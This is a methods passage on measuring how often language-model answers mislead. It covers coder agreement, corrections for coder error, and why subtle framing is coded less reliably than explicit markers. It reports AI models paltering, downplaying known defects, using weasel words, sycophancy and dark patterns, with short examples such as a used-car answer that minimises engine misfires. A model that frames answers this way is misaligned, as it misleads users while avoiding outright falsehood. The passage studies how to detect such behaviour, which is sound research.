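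The two coders gave different grades to 18 of the 60 replies that both read, and kappa for the three grades was 0.536. Only two of these disagreements were about whether the model had acted at all, and kappa for that yes-or-no question was 0.933. Kanaan and colleagues therefore used the yes-or-no version, and they disclose that they set the analysis plan after collecting the data.

### Correcting prevalence for coder error

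If researchers know how often coders make mistakes, they can correct the prevalence itself. They need two figures. Sensitivity is the share of truly misleading answers that coders flag, and specificity is the share of other answers that they leave unflagged. The flagged answers then consist of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

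Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose coders flag 20% of answers as misleading, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. The true rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.60, or 16.7%. In 100 answers, coders would correctly flag about 12 of the 17 misleading ones and wrongly flag about 8 of the other 83.

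The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity is 0.85 and sensitivity is still 0.70, the corrected rate drops to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9.1%. If specificity is 0.80, false alarms alone could explain every flag, and the corrected rate is zero. Sensitivity matters less here, since raising it from 0.70 to 0.80, with specificity at 0.90, only lowers the corrected rate from 16.7% to 14.3%. Specificity matters more because most answers in these examples are sound, so a small change in how coders treat sound answers affects many labels.

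Researchers rarely know specificity precisely enough to correct the rate reliably. If they test coders on 100 answers known to be sound and the coders judge 90 of them sound, the 95% interval for specificity is roughly 0.84 to 0.96. Even if sensitivity is exactly 0.70, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 24%. The uncorrected figure of 20% looks more precise only because it doesn't account for this uncertainty.

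The correction also requires a trusted label for each test answer. Kanaan and colleagues had plausible trusted labels in another experiment, where a program scored whether models had carried out harmful actions such as sending a payment. Three people checked 48 cases and all agreed on 45, and the researchers used their labels to estimate the program's errors. The correction reduced the difference between two warnings from 21 to 19.5 percentage points.

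The label "misleading" seldom has such a reference. If researchers use the majority vote of the same coders, sensitivity and specificity measure how closely each coder follows the group, and a mistake that everyone makes counts as correct. Planted content avoids this circularity. In the study of planted dark patterns by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, each coder had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.98, but these error rates would not apply to answers that mislead more subtly. Testing what readers believe after reading an answer would give a reference closer to the definition of misleading, but it would cost much more.

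### Estimating error without a reference

Latent-class models estimate coders' error rates from their votes alone. They assume that every answer has one true label that nobody observes. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979, which estimates separate error rates for each coder. The procedure commonly starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote. The program compares each coder's votes with these labels to estimate error rates, then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to coders who seem more accurate. It repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

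A simplified version, with equally skilled coders, works for the voting example. It has three unknowns: the prevalence, the sensitivity and the specificity. The four vote counts must add up to 100, so they provide three independent figures, just enough for a solution. The result is a prevalence of 21%, a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.91. (The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which coders are usually wrong.)

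This estimate assumes that coders make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. The same votes would be expected if 8.3% of the answers misled everyone, 46.7% misled nobody, and the other 45% were borderline, with each coder having a one-in-three chance of flagging them. All three coders would again flag 10 answers, two would flag 10, one would flag 20, and 60 would get no flags. In the first account, 21% of answers are misleading and coders make mistakes, while in the second nobody is mistaken and nearly half of the answers are open to dispute. Three votes per answer cannot distinguish between these accounts, but ten could, because the borderline answers would tend to collect three or four flags each.

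Coders can also share blind spots. If none of them sees the product list, they may all approve the remark that hides option C's filter. Their agreement would then raise the model's estimates of both the probability that the remark is sound and the coders' accuracy.

Chen and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's method more modestly, to identify and remove weak coders. Eighteen people checked model answers against source texts, some of which were very long. In the first round, two coders labeled each sentence, and more joined, up to a total of six, if there was no clear majority. The researchers then removed several weak coders, and three of the remaining coders labeled each answer in the second round.

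At the end of training, individual coders were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If coders were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, the second figure should be at least 92%, so they probably shared some errors. Calling in more coders only after a disagreement would leave the wrong agreed labels, about one in nine, unchecked. Checking a random sample of unanimous labels would show how common such errors are in the main coding.

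### Similar rates despite low agreement

Coders can disagree about individual answers and still report similar rates. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used prompts designed to provoke six dark patterns in 14 models. Three of these models also labeled all the answers, and three people coded a sample of 1,680 for comparison. The paper notes that the automated coders' summary statistics stayed consistent although kappa was low for some categories. The same reasoning applies to human coders.

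Two coders' overall rates can match because their different mistakes cancel out. If each coder flags 20 of 100 answers but they agree on only 8 of the flagged answers, both report a prevalence of 20%, while kappa is 0.25. Matching rates are weak evidence of accuracy, since both could be wrong by the same amount.

The rates in *DarkBench* did not match this closely. The three automated coders found dark patterns in 32%, 43% and 48% of cases, and sycophancy in 4%, 8% and 13%. The order of the tested models was more stable, and the same four models had the lowest overall rates every time. This can happen because, under the correction formula, the observed rate rises steadily with the true rate if a coder does better than chance and has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model. A strict coder and a lenient one will then report different levels but rank the models the same way, apart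 from sampling error.

That no longer holds when coders make more mistakes on some models than on others, for instance because one model writes longer answers or uses a style the coder dislikes. This may have happened with "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarizing it). Two of the automated coders found less of it in Claude 3 Opus than in GPT-4 (29% versus 38%, and 66% versus 72%), while the third found more (60% versus 44%). Kappa between the automated and human coders for this category was only 0.42 to 0.56. A researcher who wants to rely on a ranking despite low kappa should therefore check each coder's ranking separately, both overall and for each category, and compare error rates between models wherever trusted labels exist.

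## Why subtle framing is coded less reliably than explicit markers

Coders' error rates can also differ between labels. Explicit markers, such as a stated figure, a loaded word or a vague qualifier, are visible in the wording. Subtle framing creates a misleading impression through selection, emphasis, omission or implication, with no single false statement. Coders usually agree less about framing, and if they also miss more of it, framing will look rarer than it is. The fairest comparison is within one study, where the same coders read the same texts.

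### Labels compared within a study

In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) had four versions of a small language model summarize financial texts, then sorted the quantities it made up by how hard they are to detect. Amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion", are the easiest to detect. Bare numbers, such as "3.3 billion", are harder, and claims that only imply a quantity, such as "revenue increased", are the hardest. Two coders independently checked 200 summaries against their sources. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88 for currency amounts, 0.66 for bare numbers and 0.45 for implied quantities.

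Li and Liu don't say who the two coders were. The summaries may have been coded by Li and Liu themselves, which would make the figures weaker evidence of how outsiders would apply the rules.

Kappa falls in the expected order, but partly for reasons other than subtlety. Most of the 34 disagreements about bare numbers arose because the rules left unclear whether the "3.3 billion" in "USD 3.3 billion" counted as a second error. Most of the 50 disagreements about implied quantities involved the untuned model, which often repeated phrases such as "remained stable" from the source. Checking the source more carefully should have settled many of these. When the source contained no amounts, the coders agreed perfectly on currency figures, because any such figure had to be invented.

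The contrast is sharper in a study of false news about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a small model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged with deliberately lighting fires. They trained other copies of the model on corrected posts or neutral text. Two coders labeled 240 accounts of the fires without knowing how each copy had been trained.

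| Label | Answers on which the coders differed | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit claim of arrests for arson | 0 | 1.00 |
| Wrong number of people charged | 0 | 1.00 |
| Unsupported figure for the share of fires with a given cause | 1 | 0.80 |
| Recommendation that rests on an unsupported premise | 6 | 0.68 |
| Overstated legal status | 22 | 0.56 |
| Whether the answer responds to the prompt | 114 | 0.12 |

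For the first two labels, coders only had to find a claim or a number. To recognize an overstated legal status, they also had to judge whether the wording claimed more than the police had. Kappa was lowest for a label unrelated to deception or missing facts, because coders had different standards for what counts as a response. Tian and Rizoiu did not use that label in their analysis.

*When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) makes it possible to compare coder agreement on six rhetorical techniques. A Llama model wrote 200 articles, some as propaganda and some as neutral news. Three coders (two of the authors and a member of their lab) marked every phrase that used a technique. One coder read all 200 articles, and each of the others read half. The table gives weighted kappas for the number of times coders found each technique in an article, with four or more counted as one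 category. The penalty for disagreement grows with the square of the difference, so counts of 0 and 4 are penalized 16 times as much as counts of 0 and 1.

| Technique | First 100 articles | Second 100 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Loaded language | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Flag-waving | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Name-calling | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Exaggeration or minimization | 0.56 | 0.56 |
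| Doubt | 0.46 | 0.30 |

Doubt, questioning the credibility of someone or something, came last in both halves. A question about a politician's honesty may be fair or manipulative, and its wording often doesn't show which. Exaggeration came second to last, probably because coders need to know how large something really is before they can say a text exaggerates it.

Appeal to fear does not fit a simple contrast between explicit and subtle labels. Its definition refers to the writer's aim of causing anxiety, which coders have to infer, yet it had the highest agreement in both halves. The wording of the articles may explain this. The model had instructions to write propaganda in a passionate and urgent tone, and it produced openly fearful phrases such as "the brink of a catastrophic military conflict".

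These kappas may also be higher than they would be for ordinary model answers. Blunt propaganda and neutral news differ greatly in how often they use most of these techniques, so coders can more easily reach similar counts. Two coders can also report the same count for an article after marking different phrases.

In *RAGTruth*, Niu and colleagues divided their models' errors into evident and subtle ones, but their agreement figures combine both classes, so they can't be used to compare agreement between the two.

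### The steps behind each label

Coders can often find a marker by checking the text against a list. In the vacuum-cleaner answer, a coder who is looking for vague qualifiers only has to notice the word "may". Framing takes at least three steps. The answer says that option C is great too but costs a bit more than option B. To label this as paltering, a coder has to:

1. know that option C has the filter the shopper asked for, and that the product list does not specify option B's filter;
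2. infer what the shopper will conclude, presumably that the main difference between B and C is the price;
3. decide whether this conclusion is far enough from the facts to count as misleading, given that the answer only says option B "may" meet the requirement.

Errors accumulate over these steps. Suppose a coder has a 90% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others. She will flag 90% of the misleading texts that take one step, but only 73% (0.9³) of those that take three. Two such coders will both flag 81% of the one-step texts and 53% of the three-step ones.

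Content analysts distinguish manifest content, which is on the surface of a text, from latent content, which coders have to work out. In *Rethinking Validity and Reliability in Content Analysis* (1999), Potter and Levine-Donnerstein divide latent content into pattern and projective content. Pattern content is indicated by several cues in the text together, which coders can learn to recognize. With projective content, coders have to rely on their own understanding to decide what the text means.

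Paltering can be either kind of latent content, depending on the codebook. If the rule is to flag any recommendation that leaves out a known defect, coders look for a pattern. If the rule is to flag any answer that would mislead a reader, coders rely much more on their own judgment and will agree only if they imagine similar readers.

Inferring what someone else thinks or feels can be difficult even with training and background information. Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026), in *CEI*, had three trained coders read 300 short scenes. Each scene described the situation and the people in it, then gave a remark whose literal meaning could be misleading. The coders chose which of eight emotions the speaker felt. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 across the five kinds of indirect speech, and all three coders agreed on only 14% of the scenes. In one scene, someone whose sibling keeps leaving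 them to cook says it's fine and they can make dinner again. One coder chose sadness, another surprise and the third joy.

Agreement is harder with eight options than with a yes-or-no question, and Chun and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous remarks. Judging what a speaker feels also differs from judging what a reader will believe. But a definition of paltering that mentions intent requires a similar guess about what the speaker intends, and nobody can check that guess when the speaker is a language model. Coders can at least test a guess about readers by asking some of them what they believe.

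### How much label frequency explains

Rare labels can lower kappa even when coders apply them carefully, but label frequency had little effect in the financial study. The coders agreed on 83% of the summaries for bare numbers and 75% for implied quantities. If yes and no had been equally common, those rates would have produced kappas of 0.66 and 0.50. The published values are 0.66 and 0.45, so label frequency lowered kappa by at most about 0.05.

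The rarity of the label lowered kappa more in the bushfire study. The coders agreed on 90.8% of the answers for overstated legal status, which would give a kappa of 0.82 if half of the answers had the label. The actual kappa was 0.56, which implies that each coder applied the label to only about 12% of answers. But the label's rarity does not explain why the coders disagreed on 22 answers. Assuming that they answered only yes or no, both coders flagged about 17 of the 39 answers that at least one flagged.

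The coders disagreed much less about other rare labels in that study. The main comparison contained only 19 answers that claimed arrests for arson, and the coders agreed on all of them. The kappa of 0.80 for an unsupported share of fires fits two answers that both coders flagged and one that only one coder flagged. That value is very unstable with so few cases, but it shows that coders can agree on a rare label when they only have to look for a number.

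It is unclear how frequency affected agreement on the doubt technique in the propaganda articles, because a weighted kappa does not show how often the coders found it.

### Where the pattern reverses

In one 2024 study, coders agreed more on whether an answer left out an argument than on whether it added one, even though an omission leaves no text to mark. Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, gave a model up to three arguments on each side of a disputed question, such as whether schools should require uniforms, and had it turn them into a neutral answer. Ten hired coders checked 274 answers, with five coders per answer, and could see the question and all the arguments. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for omissions and 0.60 for additions.

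The list of arguments probably explains the difference. To find omissions, coders only had to look in the answer for each of at most six arguments. Finding additions meant deciding whether every statement in the answer came from one of those arguments, which is harder when the model has paraphrased them. The list let coders check for omissions much as they would check for an explicit marker. The physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues, however, had no list of risks to check against, and they agreed little on whether an answer communicated the risks.

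However, Chang and colleagues gave their coders an easier task than coding paltering. They counted an argument as omitted only if the model dropped it completely, and they classed partly dropped arguments as ambiguous errors. The coders also did not have to judge whether a missing argument would mislead anyone. The alpha of 0.73 therefore applies only to the first of the three steps, noticing what is missing.

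Weasel words are visible in the wording, yet they had the lowest alpha of the four tactics in the main study by Liang and colleagues, who describe them as subtle. A coder can easily find "may", "some" or "likely", but honest writing uses them too. To call them weasel words, she has to decide whether the model is avoiding a clear statement it could have made.

That decision can depend on facts the coders did not have. In one shopping conversation from Liang and colleagues, a customer wants a television with HDR, a feature that improves contrast. The product list does not specify whether any of the three options has HDR. After RLHF, the model reported that options B and C were "likely" to have it and that option A did not specify it. Someone who reads only the answer would probably take "likely" as a fair summary of the product data, and would need the list to see that the model had no basis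 for treating the three options differently.

A codebook could define weasel words as any use of a word on a fixed list. Coders would then agree almost perfectly, but the label would also cover justified expressions of uncertainty, and a model that hedged uncertain answers would look worse than one that stated them confidently. High agreement on an explicit marker is useful only if the marker is a good sign of the problem the researcher wants to count.

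The coders who judged paltering also lacked the facts available to the model, but this probably doesn't fully explain their low agreement. In several published examples from the same set of scenarios, the answer discloses the drawback and then plays it down. One answer about a used car mentions the engine misfires but adds that they may be easy to fix for someone handy. A coder can recognize this spin without more facts, but still has to decide whether it is misleading enough to count as paltering.

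Whether a label is explicit or subtle is therefore a rough guide to how well coders will agree. Agreement seems to depend more on whether coders can compare the text with something definite, such as a number, a list of facts or a written rule, and on how much they still have to judge after comparing.

### When the guidelines leave implicit meaning open

Coders can also disagree because the codebook does not tell them which meaning to label. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students code the sentences of 22 TED talks, with two students per talk. The students first decided whether a sentence expressed an evaluation. If it did, they labeled it as an emotion, a judgment of someone's behavior or character, an assessment of a thing, or more than one of these. Alpha for these three kinds of evaluation ranged from −0.04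 to 0.54 across eleven subject areas.

The guidelines told students to consider the overall meaning of each sentence but did not specify whether to label its explicit meaning, its implicit meaning or both, and students did not record which they had labeled. For the sentence "You just tend to remember the occasional miss, you do," one student labeled an implied judgment of a person, while the other labeled an assessment of a thing. Imamovic and colleagues conclude that this gap in the guidelines contributed to the low agreement, and they recommend that future codebooks specify which level of meaning to label.

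The study has no separate agreement figures for explicit and implicit meaning, so it cannot show how much the gap contributed. The students sometimes disagreed about explicit wording too. One saw no evaluation in "we got really badly lost", despite the word "badly". In a longer sentence, one student's label reflected only "furious" and the other's only "absolutely". Most of the students were also coding in a foreign language, and pairs did not discuss their disagreements after coding.

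Fuoli and colleagues' 2022 study of metaphors in film reviews, which Imamovic and colleagues cite, provides better evidence. Its coders agreed least on implicit evaluation. The study used a version of kappa that assumes a fixed level of chance agreement, so a rare label would not lower the result the way it lowers Cohen's kappa.

A codebook for misleading answers can easily fail to specify whether coders should label what a sentence states or what it implies. If an answer calls a risky fund's past returns strong, one coder may find the sentence accurate as stated, while another may find it misleading because of what it implies about future returns. Asking coders to judge the two separately would show whether they disagree about the facts or about the implication.

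### Remedies

The most direct way to help coders catch omissions is to give them the facts that the model had. This worked for Chang and colleagues, and it let Salvi and colleagues' coders check claims about e-books against a catalog. But coders then know more than an ordinary reader. Once they know that option C has the filter, they may find it hard to imagine what a shopper without this information would conclude, and may overestimate how obvious the omission is. Researchers could avoid this by having coders write down the answer's apparent message before seeing the facts.

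A second remedy is to replace one broad question with several narrow ones. Matthes and Kohring proposed this for news in *The Content Analysis of Media Frames* (2008). Their coders labeled each element of a frame separately, such as the problem presented, who was held responsible and the solution recommended, so they didn't have to recognize the frame as an abstract whole. A statistical procedure then grouped articles with similar combinations of elements.

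In a follow-up experiment in the bushfire study, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the legal wording in the training texts independently, and coders labeled each separately in the model's answers. The two coders agreed on all 60 answers in the main analysis about whether the answer claimed arrests and whether it gave the figure 183. When the training texts had the correct number, 24, but described the people as arrested for arson, 58% of the answers repeated the arrest claim. A single label for misleading answers would not have shown that the wording alone could lead the model to make the false arrest claim.

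Researchers can ask narrow questions only if they know in advance what they are looking for. Tian and Rizoiu could ask about arrests because they had chosen the false posts themselves. For an unfamiliar set of answers, a researcher can ask more general questions and list the problems to look for, as Li, Barry and colleagues did in their study of sycophancy. But a list makes coders less likely to notice a tactic that is not on it.

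The evidence that training improves agreement is mixed. Before coding the model-written articles, the three coders in the study by Jose and colleagues practiced and then decided whether each of 500 news articles was propaganda. Cohen's kappa was 0.62 for one pair and 0.60 for the other. After the coders discussed their disagreements and coded the articles again, it rose to 0.87 and 0.84, partly reflecting what they had agreed on during the discussion. The same pairs' scores of 0.85 and 0.81 on the model-written articles are stronger evidence because the coders had not discussed those articles. However, those articles were probably easier to code because the model was told to write either blunt propaganda or neutral news.

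The same trained coders reached only 0.30 to 0.46 on doubt. The coders in *CEI* were also trained, and the students who coded TED talks had practiced for a semester. Training seems to help most when coders can turn their disagreements into a clearer rule, such as one for when a quoted insult counts as name-calling, and less when each new text raises a different question about what someone meant.

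None of these studies tested the remedies on the same answers, so their effects cannot be ranked. The remedies also address different steps. Supplying the facts helps coders notice an omission, narrow questions separate the inference about the reader from the final verdict, and discussing examples helps coders agree on how misleading an answer must be to count. A study of paltering probably needs all three, and it should supply the facts first because practice won't help coders notice the omission of a fact they don't know.

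### How missed framing distorts prevalence

Suppose an explicit marker and a framing tactic each occur in 20% of answers. Coders catch 90% of the markers but only 40% of the framing, perhaps because they don't have the facts the model had. They also wrongly apply each label to 2% of the answers that don't warrant it, and all mistakes are independent.

| Rule for counting an answer | Measured prevalence of the marker | Measured prevalence of the framing |
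|---|---|---|
| One coder flags it | 19.6% | 9.6% |
| At least two of three coders flag it | 19.5% | 7.1% |
| At least one of three coders flags it | 24.7% | 20.4% |

With one coder, the marker looks twice as common as the framing, although they are equally common. A majority vote widens this gap. When each coder is more likely to miss a case than to catch it, two out of three are even less likely to catch it, so the vote finds only 35% of the framing. The last row is close to the true rate for framing only because false alarms happen to offset the missed cases.

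Unequal error rates can make a model appear to improve when its misleading answers have only shifted from explicit markers to subtle framing. Suppose that before further training, 20% of a model's answers contain explicit markers and another 10% contain subtle framing. Afterward, the figures are 10% and 20%, so the total is still 30%. Ignoring false alarms, a coder who catches 90% of the markers and 40% of the framing would find 22% before training (18% + 4%) and 17% after it (9% + 8%). A researcher might conclude that the training had reduced misleading content by almost a quarter.

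A search for explicit markers can miss misleading answers. After training on the false posts, the models claimed arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers about the bushfires, but only seven of the 15 gave the false figure of 183. The others gave different numbers, such as 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the answers that told the false story.

Low agreement does not prove that a measured rate is too low, because coders can also see framing where there is none. If the coders in the example caught 40% of the framing but wrongly flagged 15% of the other answers, one coder would report the correct prevalence of 20%, but 60% of the flagged answers would not contain the tactic.

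Researchers need the sensitivity and specificity of each label to tell whether coders tend to miss a tactic or mark it where it is absent. They can measure both by planting known examples of each tactic among ordinary answers, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues did with dark patterns, but they would need many more examples per tactic than that study used. It had only eight replies in which the chatbot slipped in an unrelated topic, too few to correct a prevalence figure.
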